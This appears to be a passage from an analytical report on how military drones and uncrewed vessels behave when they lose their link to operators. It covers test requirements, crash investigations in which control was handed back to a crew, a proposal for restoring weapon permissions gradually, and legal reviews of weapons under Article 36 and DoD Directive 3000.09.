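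Congress replaced that rule in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reprints the new text, which covers medium and large drone ships. Every construction contract must require a demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours without maintenance or repair. The Navy must certify to Congress that the demonstration succeeded before it can accept a ship. Until it does, it may pay most companies no more than 80% of the contract's financing, or 90% for small businesses.

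The text requires 720 hours without repair "on any of the following" two systems: the main propulsion (including fuel and lubricating oil) and the electrical supply. This could mean that neither system may be repaired during the run, or that only one of them has to run that long without repair. The first reading makes more sense because a ship needs both systems, but the wording doesn't rule out the second.

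The law also allows the test to take place on land, but a test stand doesn't reproduce the ship's rolling, the salt air or the effect of a week of waves on the fuel in the tank. Blue Water, a company developing drone ships, tested its propulsion system at sea and passed 1,000 hours in January 2026, according to Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026). The setup included power generation, fuel cleaning and a full set of sensors. This is more realistic than a test stand, but the announcement gives only the total hours. Running for 1,000 hours over many outings, with maintenance in between, would be much easier than running for 720 hours in a row.

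A 720-hour run without a failure is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average of one failure every 240 hours. The six passes don't improve on this much, because they came from six different systems, and one engine's good record is little evidence of another's reliability. The rule also leaves out navigation, collision avoidance and communications, so a ship could meet it and still fail to detect a fishing boat.

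The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would begin to fill that gap by requiring the Navy to ensure that its drone ships can operate when communications are denied or intermittent, and when navigation signals are degraded or unavailable. The Navy would have to take whatever actions are necessary and then brief Congress, including on how the vessels would adapt, recover or end a mission. This is milder than the duty to certify the boats that Defense One (2026) describes.

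The bill does not specify how long an outage the Navy should prepare for, and it requires no test. It also lists loss of communications and loss of navigation separately, so the Navy could prepare for each without preparing for both at once. Congress had still not agreed on the defense act in mid-November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

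Meanwhile, the Navy ordered 30 medium drone ships in September 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*).

### Two accidents off California in 2025

Smaller boats have had more publicly reported trouble. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone sped past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy command told the news site DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy command didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

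The second accident happened a few weeks later, during a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. BlackSea Technologies had built one of the boats and its rival Saronic the other. Reuters obtained videos of the accident. In the footage, the moving boat appears to continue on its course after the impact, according to The Maritime Executive (2025).

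A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon afterward paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. Because the source is anonymous and neither the Navy nor the two boatbuilders would comment, the cause is less certain than if an Air Force board had found it.

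If the source is right, the link that failed was between two pieces of software, and neither jamming nor terrain was involved. A test that cut only the radio link to shore might have missed this failure. Testers would also need to cut the connection between the autonomy software and the boat's controls, and check that the engine stops.

In the June accident, a command reached the engine when it never should have, which is nearly the opposite of a lost link. The engine of a boat under tow could be physically locked out, and testers could then send start commands to confirm that it stays off.

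The collision also shows how little time a fast boat has to avoid an obstacle. At 30 knots it covers 500 meters in 32 seconds, so its own sensors have to detect the obstacle whether or not an operator is in contact with the boat.

### The trial nobody has reported

No public trial appears to have combined weeks at sea, no crew, no link and realistic traffic. The main runs each supply part of it:

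| Run | Length | People who could step in | Contact with operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter's return from Hawaii, 2018 | Ten days | Escort crew | No reported cut |
| Nomad, 2021 | 4,421 nautical miles | Operators ashore | Commanded from shore |
| Six engine systems, by December 2024 | 30 days each | None allowed | Not part of the test |
| Defiant, September 2025 | Five days | Not stated | Not stated |
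| Sea Hunter after RIMPAC, 2026 | Over 2,000 nautical miles | Not stated | Not stated |
| Seahawk with the carrier group, 2026 | Still at sea in October | Crews of nearby ships | Within the group's network |

Only the engine tests ran for 30 days without human intervention, and they did not cover navigation or collision avoidance. Sea Hunter's ten-day trial probably came closest to testing everything a vessel must do without a crew or operator, though an escort was standing by.

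The missing trial could be run with existing technology. The Navy could send a ship on a 30-day loop with its links switched off except for one short report every two days. An escort would stay over the horizon, able to send a stop command on a separate radio. It would need to track the ship with its own radar, and its crew would board only in an emergency, which would end the run. At some point the operators should skip an acknowledgment without warning the software team.

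Traffic would be the hardest part of the trial to arrange. If the ship met another vessel at close range once every two days, it would have 15 encounters in a month, and handling all 15 correctly would still be consistent with an underlying error rate of 18%. Testers would have to add staged encounters near the coast, in which crewed boats cross the ship's path, stop in front of it or break the collision rules.

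## Experiments and accidents in which operators regain control

Autonomous systems have to return to human control after losing contact, whether the system is a ship that has spent a month alone or a drone that lost its link for a minute behind a ridge. This handover can be dangerous, and several drones have crashed within moments of an operator taking control.

### What can go wrong when contact returns

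When operators regain control, their information may be out of date. When the crew of the Reaper lost in December 2014 regained their link, they found that the aircraft's generator had failed and it was running on batteries. According to the U.S. Air Force report, they switched off nonessential systems, programmed a route toward an emergency landing crew and turned off the satellite link. By the time the landing crew gained control, the battery voltage was too low for a safe landing, and they had to ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

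Commands may also take effect late. Suppose an operator orders a 10-degree left turn three times because the drone doesn't seem to respond. If the network stores the orders and delivers them together, the drone turns 30 degrees. An order to fly due east would be safer, because repeating it doesn't change the heading further. Designers can also give each command an expiry time, but then the clocks on the ground and in the drone must match. If commands expire after two seconds and the drone's clock runs three seconds fast, the drone will reject every order it receives.

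Two crews may both believe they control the same drone. If a ship takes over a drone after a shore station loses contact, the shore crew may not know about the handover when their link returns. One remedy is to number each period of control and have the drone accept only commands with the highest number it has received. The shore station's commands might carry a 7, for example, and the ship's an 8. The drone should also report each rejected command, or the shore crew may keep trying to steer it.

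The controls on the operator's desk may not match what the vehicle is doing. A throttle lever stays where the pilot left it, even if the onboard software has since changed the engine power. When the pilot regains control, the power may jump to the lever's setting.

### The Reaper that lost power when its link returned

This happened to the Reaper that crashed on 22 August 2023. It was landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, although it belonged to a wing based at Creech in Nevada. The U.S. Air Force report gives the sequence to the second:

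| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | The aircraft touches down, and the pilot sets the throttle to idle |
| 02:02:14 | The uplink fails, and the aircraft goes to full power by itself |
| 02:02:23 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 02:02:29 | The uplink returns, and the engine drops to idle to match the pilot's lever |
| 02:02:33 | The aircraft reaches its highest point and stalls |
| 02:02:40 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and pitches the nose steeply up |
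| 02:02:44 | The aircraft hits the runway |

A Reaper cancels its lost-link procedure as soon as the uplink returns. If the pilot was flying manually before the loss, the pilot's settings immediately take effect again. Crews are therefore supposed to move the throttle to full power during the outage, or switch off the ground transmitter so that the link cannot return at a bad moment.

Recordings from the control station indicate that the crew knew the aircraft was going around but did not know it had entered its lost-link mode. They had overlooked a loud beep, a red warning and a change of camera. This is an example of mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about which mode a system is in or who controls it.

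Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on Reapers and was qualified to instruct. The crew had had link problems every day of their deployment, and the standard briefing before each flight covered how to respond to them.

The length of the outage probably mattered too. The aircraft might have continued its landing roll if the link had returned after one second, and it would probably have climbed away safely if the link had stayed down for another minute. A test that used only one-second and one-minute outages could have missed the danger of outages between those lengths.

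The pilot's control settings can also differ from the automatic system's commands without a lost link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* describes a Reaper whose automatic takeoff and landing system commanded full power while the pilot's lever was still at idle. When control passed to the pilot, the engine had too little power.

### The Predator B that crashed near Nogales

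On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the flight.

According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. A matching lever did different things on each. On the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever was usually in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris.

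The pilot's console had failed to connect before takeoff. A technician swapped the processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to fix the problem. Shortly after 3 a.m., the pilot's display froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist called for a pilot at each console and required him to match the positions of their levers before switching. He skipped both steps and later said he had been in a hurry. The lever on the camera console was in the middle position, so he shut off the fuel when he took control.

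An engine warning appeared four seconds later. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing altitude but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) attributes much of this confusion to the displays. The camera console's main screen did not normally show engine data, because the camera operator didn't use it. Another screen listed warnings without putting the urgent ones first, and every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard the tone but thought it meant the backup satellite link had failed.

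According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too. The recorded data show it had not, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognized the problem. Instead, the technician switched off the ground transmitter to make the drone start its lost-link procedure. Each man later described this as his own idea. All data from the drone stopped about two minutes after the move to the second console.

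The drone started the procedure, but without an engine it could only glide. To save its batteries, it had also shut down its satellite link and the transponder that let air traffic controllers track it. It soon sank too low for the ground antennas to reach, so neither the original control station nor a mobile backup could reconnect. It hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

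The fallback might have caused problems even if the engine had been working. The pilot expected the procedure to take the drone to 15,000 feet, but another pilot had set the initial lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet before the flight. At that height, the drone would have been below its approved airspace and harder to reach by radio. The crew of the Reaper lost in May 2017 also cut their link while the wrong plan was loaded.

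The NTSB concluded that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a building across the airfield. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B. Most of his drone experience was on the smaller Predator, whose console has no such lever. He had also not completed the training on handovers.

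The equipment also made the error likely. A log had recorded 16 console lockups since December 2005, and nobody had found their cause. The design was probably at fault as well as the people, because a US Coast Guard crew had made the same mistake with a very similar drone in July 2004. They accidentally shut down its engine while switching positions, but were able to restart it.

After the crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB had not received enough information to judge whether this worked.

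### The handover of November 2015

The first fault at Nogales was in a ground console, but on 24 November 2015 a Reaper's own generator failed when the aircraft was 80 minutes from its home airfield and 20 minutes from another. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the crew flying it by satellite decided to hand it over to a landing crew at the nearer airfield. They had to arrange this through an operations center whose director was unavailable at first. The handover took place about 77 minutes after the failure, when the batteries still had enough power for a landing.

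As soon as the landing crew took control, the propeller went into reverse thrust, which pilots normally use to slow down on the ground. The aircraft slowed to about 75 knots and stalled. The landing crew typed "take it back" in a chat room, but by then the aircraft had lost its link. It fell about 8,000 feet in less than a minute, with neither crew in control. The satellite crew regained contact just above 6,000 feet, but all three of the units that controlled the aircraft's flight had failed, so the crew could only steer it into the ground away from people.

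The landing crew then wrote in the chat that their control station's calibrations were wrong. The board could not interview them, but their message fits the reverse-thrust indication that the satellite crew saw immediately after the handover. This makes the explanation much stronger than a guess based on wreckage.

The generator failure made the handover necessary, but the aircraft had enough power to land. Before anyone relied on that station in an emergency, testers could have found the calibration error by checking what each throttle position did with a working aircraft on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that misconfigured throttle settings also contributed to a Reaper crash at a Nevada range, after the pilot doing the preflight inspection skipped part of the checklist.

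The crews also had different information. The pilot at Nogales did not know that he had stopped the engine. In 2015, the satellite crew could see at once that something was wrong, but an aircraft can stall before two crews agree in a chat room on who should fly it. Keeping the previous crew connected is useful only if it can take back control within seconds.

The lock proposed after Nogales might not have prevented the 2015 crash, because a lever on a badly calibrated console can be in the right place and still send the wrong command. A better lock would compare the command the aircraft is about to receive with the one it is already following.

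### Checklists and coincidences

Handover checklists help only if the pilot keeps flying the aircraft while completing them. The pilot of a Reaper that crashed in Nevada on 7 June 2016 prioritized finishing the handover checklist and missed warnings that the aircraft was losing energy and stalling. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the pilot then added power instead of following the stall procedure, and the aircraft spiraled into the ground. Automatic checks of the control settings would give the pilot less to read during a handover.

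A crash just after a handover isn't always caused by the handover, so timing alone can mislead investigators. On 17 August 2017, a Predator pitched down 27 seconds after its launch crew in Turkey handed it to another crew. Air Force Times reports that an electrical failure had jammed part of the aircraft's tail. The new crew lost their video, but the launch crew could still watch the aircraft dive.

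### How fast operators need to react

The accidents provide only a few response times, and these can't show how a typical pilot would perform because they all come from crews whose aircraft crashed. At Kanoya, the pilot moved the throttle 11 seconds after the link returned and seven seconds after the aircraft stalled. At Nogales, the pilot had about two minutes of data after the engine stopped but didn't identify the problem.

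Simulator experiments with pilots can fill that gap. The simulator studies by Thompson's and Dean's teams measured the responses of air traffic controllers rather than pilots. O'Connor's team had helicopter pilots control a drone through a failing link, but reported only the pilots' impression that the controls were sluggish.

Suppose the time pilots take to notice and correct a mismatched throttle is lognormally distributed, with a median of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Only 21% of pilots would act within the four seconds between the link's return and the stall at Kanoya, and about 11% would take longer than the 11 seconds the Kanoya pilot took. If these invented figures were realistic, training pilots to react faster would not be enough, and designers would have to prevent the engine from dropping to idle.

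An experiment could randomly assign pilots to one of three designs, in which control returns as soon as the link does, only after the levers match the current settings, or only after the pilot confirms those settings. Each pilot would lose the link without warning while landing a simulated drone. The researchers would vary the length of the outage and the delay on the restored link. The delay matters because a pilot who waits two seconds to see the effect of a correction may make another and overcontrol the aircraft.

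The researchers should also pause the simulation and ask each pilot which mode the aircraft is in and who controls it. A pilot may move the throttle correctly for the wrong reason, and the researchers could not detect this from a record of lever movements.

Such experiments need many pilots, because a pilot who has seen one hidden mismatch will look for the next. If each pilot provides only one surprise trial, and 20 pilots all respond correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 pilots without an error.

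Software can also make a handover fail, as it did in the Drone Response tests, so experimenters would still need to check that the aircraft accepts the pilots' commands, even if they were perfectly trained.

### Taking permission away at once and returning it slowly

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a general rule for autonomous weapons. Under this rule, a weapon would lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting it failed. The weapon would regain the permission only after the evidence had stayed good for some time, an independent source had confirmed the evidence, or an operator had given fresh approval. Designers could require more than one of these conditions.

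Oktenli wants to prevent what he calls permission flapping, in which a weapon repeatedly gains and loses the ability to attack as its link or sensors hover around a threshold. Thermostats avoid a similar problem by switching a heater on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

Suppose a drone may attack only while it is in contact with its operator, and a jammer repeatedly leaves its link up for 4 seconds and down for 6. If the first valid message after each outage restores permission to attack, the drone regains permission six times a minute and holds it for 24 seconds of every minute. Each time, the operator has at most 4 seconds to look at the new picture and stop a mistaken attack. If the link must stay up for 15 seconds before permission returns, the drone never regains it while this jamming continues.

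"Never" depends on the regular pattern. If the good stretches and gaps vary randomly, some good stretches will last longer than 15 seconds. For exponentially distributed good stretches averaging *g* seconds and gaps averaging *d* seconds, the average wait for permission, counted from the first message after a gap, is:

*W* = (e^(15/*g*) − 1)(*g* + *d*)

| Average good stretch | Average gap | Average wait for permission |
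|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 6 s | 19 s |
| 30 s | 6 s | 23 s |
| 10 s | 6 s | 56 s |
| 4 s | 6 s | 7 minutes |

The rule therefore requires only a short wait when the link is good, but a much longer one when it is bad. Even the minimum wait of 15 seconds may be too long for a munition on its final approach.

An enemy can also exploit the delay. A half-second burst of jamming every 14 seconds would keep resetting the 15-second count, so a jammer that transmits less than 4% of the time could indefinitely prevent the drone from attacking. Oktenli anticipates the objection that jamming would create a safe haven for the enemy. He replies that letting a jammed weapon keep full permission doesn't defeat the jamming and only allows the weapon to act on doubtful evidence. He would still let it navigate, track targets, relay data or return to a set area, and would remove only the permissions whose supporting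 evidence had failed.

This is a good argument for restricting attacks, but not for delaying every command. An order to abort narrows what the weapon may do, so the weapon should obey it on receiving the first valid message. The same 15-second delay would be dangerous if it prevented an operator from calling off a strike.

Waiting alone also wouldn't solve the problem at Kanoya. A 15-second delay would have kept the aircraft at full power until 02:02:44, but the pilot pushed the throttle forward only after the stall. Without a stall, he might have left it at idle, and the engine would then have lost power 15 seconds later, at a higher altitude. The delay would have to be combined with a check that the controls match.

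Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, navigation data or software version later changes, the weapon would need a new permission. He does not suggest one waiting time for all weapons, since a short-range defense against a mass attack has less time to spare than a munition loitering near civilians. The essay reports no tests, so the right delay for any given system is still an open question.

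A vehicle may also need to rejoin its group before it resumes normal work. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) considers a drone that has strayed from a group patrolling a fixed circuit. If the drone restarted the circuit as soon as it returned to the patrol area, it might miss the others as they moved, so the design makes it wait in one zone until they come past.

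### What a reconnection test should record

Testers need to record what happened in the vehicle, in each control station and in the operators' minds:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The last valid message before the outage and the first one after it | How long the vehicle was out of contact |
| When each command was sent, received and carried out | Whether an old order took effect |
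| The age of the data on each operator's screen | Whether the operator acted on an old picture |
| The control settings at every station and on the vehicle | Whether taking control would change the vehicle's behavior |
| The station the vehicle obeys, and the one each crew thinks it obeys | Whether two crews, or none, believed they had control |
| The actions the vehicle has permission to take at each moment | Whether permissions returned too soon or kept switching |
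| The operator's first correct action, and any wrong ones before it | How much time the operator needed |

Oktenli suggests plotting the permission record throughout a jamming attack to see whether short bursts of interference can switch permissions on and off, or whether a brief pause in the jamming restores them too early.

All of these records should be timed against a common clock. In the Nogales investigation, the control station's log shows all data stopping at 03:35:03, but an air traffic controller lost the drone's transponder signal at 03:39:45. A separate monitoring center received the drone's last altitude report at 03:35. The controller's clock may have been wrong by nearly five minutes, which is far longer than the whole sequence from touchdown to crash at Kanoya.

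## Legal weapons reviews of behavior without communications

An armed system that has lost contact with its operators may reach a target when nobody can call it off. Lawyers are supposed to consider this in a weapons review before the weapon enters service. In this review, a state examines whether a new weapon or its intended use would breach international law.

### The duty to review a new weapon

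Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon and also applies to weapons bought from abroad. Each state designs its own procedure and can keep the results secret.

A munition that is lawful while its operator is watching might become unlawful if it is over a town after an hour without contact. Lawyers who reviewed only the warhead and the normal mode would miss this, so they need to treat the lost-link procedure as part of the weapon. They also need to know the procedure's timer setting, which can determine whether a munition completes an attack or breaks it off.

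The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the country. The Pentagon has still required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Its policy on weapons that can select targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. The 2023 version requires the armed services to obtain a legal review before they buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

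In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive parts of the process. The 2012 version of the directive expressly ruled out waiving the legal review, but the 2023 version's waiver clause has no such exception. The change may have little effect, because the services' general duty to obtain a legal review is in a part of the directive that the waiver clause does not cover.

### Old targets and new ones

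An operator may send a munition to destroy a particular truck carrying a rocket launcher, and the munition may lose its link on the way. If it hits that truck, a person chose the target and the software only guided the munition, whereas the software chose the target if the munition hits another truck that it found by itself.

The 2023 directive uses the same distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. So if the order is to destroy "any launcher of this model" rather than "the three launchers by the river", the software chooses the targets instead of a person.

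The distinction is harder to apply when the target moves. In an invented example, the truck drives off at 10 meters per second just as the link fails, and the munition has to find it again. The area has on average one similar truck per 10 square kilometers, and bystanders come dangerously close to the target about once every 20 minutes.

| Time since the operator's last picture | Area the truck could have reached | Chance of a similar truck in that area | Chance that a bystander has come close |
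|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.07 km² | 0.7% | 1% |
| 1 minute | 1.1 km² | 11% | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 4.5 km² | 36% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 28 km² | 94% | 22% |

The munition will almost certainly find the right truck after 15 seconds, but after five minutes it will probably have several trucks to choose from, and picking one is close to selecting a new target. A munition that kept the truck in view of its own camera throughout would avoid this problem, but a bystander could still come close to the truck.

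Under Article 57 of the same treaty, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An operator with live video might notice a bus pulling up beside the truck. Once the link fails, only the munition's own sensors could detect the bus, and its software may not treat the bus as a reason to call off the attack.

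The law does not require every weapon to be recallable. An artillery shell, for example, cannot be recalled once fired, and a munition that loses contact 15 seconds before impact is in much the same position. The comparison fails if the munition circles for two hours after losing contact and then attacks, because the facts behind the operator's decision may have changed completely by then.

### What testers need to give the reviewer

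A reviewer needs different test results depending on whether the weapon may only finish an attack or may also choose new targets:

| Evidence | Finishing an attack on a chosen target | Selecting a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of time and area | The longest possible time between the operator's last picture and impact, and how far the target could move in that time | How long and how far the weapon can search, including when it has a false position |
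| Abort behavior | What happens when the link fails just before and just after the point of no return, and where an aborted munition comes down | Whether the weapon stops searching when its time runs out, and whether it obeys an abort order during a brief recovery of the link |
| Error rates | How often it loses the target and hits something else | How often it selects a civilian object, for each object it sees and for each hour of searching |
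| Changes in surroundings | Whether it detects people or vehicles that arrive after the last picture | Whether its error rate holds in places with different traffic, weather and buildings |

Error rates are especially important for a weapon that searches for targets, because its sensors detect many more objects. Suppose its software misclassifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target, and 500 civilian vehicles pass its camera every hour. The chance of at least one mistake in an hour is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. If two of every 1,000 vehicles are real targets and the software recognizes 90% of them, about 36% of the vehicles it selects will be civilian.

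To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, testers would have to show the software about 3,000 civilian vehicles and find no mistakes. The vehicles would also have to be as varied as those in the places where the weapon will be used, because a perfect record on 3,000 pictures of parked vans would be poor evidence of how well the software recognizes tractors.

The 2023 directive requires realistic testing that accounts for possible enemy action. But neither the directive nor DoD Manual 5000.101 specifies a link-loss test, so a reviewer may have to ask for one.

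The directive also requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including weapons. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, a legal review based on traffic in one region could easily become outdated if nobody checks how the weapon performs in another.

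### How Directive 3000.09 changed

The 2012 directive had a rule specifically about lost links. If communications failed or became degraded, semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them were not to select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
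| Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms after link loss | No engagement of newly selected targets | No equivalent rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot stay within those limits | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the changes are substantial |

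The omission is less significant than it looks, because the 2012 rule was a condition for using the ordinary approval process. A weapon that did not meet it could still enter service if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip this senior review only if it has no mode intended for operation as an autonomous weapon. A weapon with a lost-link mode designed to select new targets needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. The same weapon could therefore go to the same level of officials under either version.

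The 2023 wording makes an accidental change of mode easier to overlook. A program office could classify a drone as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to select targets, without checking what its software does when it loses contact. The old rule specified the condition to test, so a tester could cut the link, place a target no operator had selected in front of the drone and see whether it attacked.

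Other parts of the new version are stricter. Under the 2012 wording, someone could have argued that requesting input was enough, even if the link was jammed and the weapon received no reply. The 2023 wording requires the weapon to obtain the input, so a weapon that is outside its limits and out of contact has to terminate the engagement.

This duty begins before the link fails. A weapon approved to search 100 square kilometers for two hours could lose contact in the first minute and keep selecting targets for the remaining 119 minutes. The reviewer's decision about the area and time limits therefore matters far more than the termination rule.

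A weapon also needs a new senior review if officials expect enemy countermeasures substantially different from those they considered before. A munition approved for use against an enemy with few jammers might need another review before a war against one with many. This provision could matter a great deal to testers, even though the 2023 revision, as Breaking Defense reported, added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

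### A supervised weapon with nobody supervising it

Some ships and bases have automatic guns because incoming missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The 2023 directive exempts many such weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets. The operator must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

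If the link between the operator and the gun fails, the operator loses that ability. A gun that nobody can stop during jamming seems not to qualify for the exemption, because the design must let operators intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. A program office could argue that the gun still qualifies because the definition concerns how engineers designed it, but this reading seems weaker. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a ruling on the question.

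The 2012 exemption covered only the defense of crewed installations and the onboard defense of crewed platforms, where a manual backup is fairly easy to provide. On a crewed ship, for example, a sailor beside the gun could cut its power. The 2023 version added weapons that defend a base or ship over a network and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Supervising these weapons is more likely to depend on a radio link. For uncrewed vehicles, the text doesn't even limit the exemption to urgent or mass attacks.

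Engineers could make the gun stop when regular messages from its operator cease for a set time. If it can engage a new target every five seconds, a 60-second timer would let it engage about 12 before stopping, and a 2-second timer at most one. But the shorter timer would also let an enemy disable the gun with a brief burst of jamming. A missile detected nine kilometers away and traveling at 300 meters per second arrives in 30 seconds, possibly before the link recovers.

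Whether a gun should stop firing when it loses contact with its operators depends partly on what it protects. Losing an undefended drone boat is expensive but kills no one on board, so stopping the gun is easier to justify there than on a ship with 200 sailors. Testers could cut the link during a simulated mass attack, send a remotely controlled fishing boat toward the gun, and check whether the gun fires and whether anyone can stop it.

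### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No update appears to be public as of late November 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The annual reviews are new, but the original 2012 text already required officials to reissue, cancel or certify it within five years.

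The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Operators can neither monitor nor correct a system if both links have failed. The officials rewriting the directive will have to decide whether limits set before launch count as control.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

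Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS discusses the broader change of treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This could help reviews account for lost links, because the sensor, software and missile may be on different vehicles, and a review of the missile alone could miss what happens when it loses contact with the sensor.

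A revision of Pentagon targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But jamming could cut that person off from the system.

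The Pentagon is also trying to speed up legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. Under a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September, lawyers should generally finish them within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* and an official announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The ten days exclude the time spent gathering that information, so the deadline does not necessarily shorten testing. But lawyers can finish a review on time without a link-loss test if nobody lists one as necessary information.

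Outsiders may never learn whether reviewers asked what a weapon does after losing contact with its operators. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process in Directive 3000.09. Even if the lost-link procedures must stay secret, the Pentagon could publish how many reviews included a link-loss test without naming any weapon.

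### Other states and the Geneva talks

Sweden, the United Kingdom and Australia all belong to Additional Protocol I but organize their weapons reviews differently. Sweden has had a standing delegation of legal, military, medical and technical members since 1974, which can ask for changes to a weapon's design or limits on its use. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence doctrine center carry out the reviews. Australia described its process in a 2018 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, and has argued that reviews are an important safeguard.

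None of the three appears to have published a review that examines behavior after link loss. Conditions on use would be a good way to address this problem. For example, reviewers could approve a drone like ALMA, which was tested in Sweden, only for missions in which it stops searching when it loses contact.

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that a group of government experts adopted its final report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts' report sets out "elements for an instrument" that could be a basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).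 The experts did not decide whether the instrument should be binding, so their report does not oblige any state to change its weapons.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention. If a future legal instrument used that definition, a drone that selected new targets after losing its link could count as autonomous, even if people chose every target while the link worked. In that case, a state could not avoid the rules by calling the lost-link mode a backup.

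The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. They finished early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

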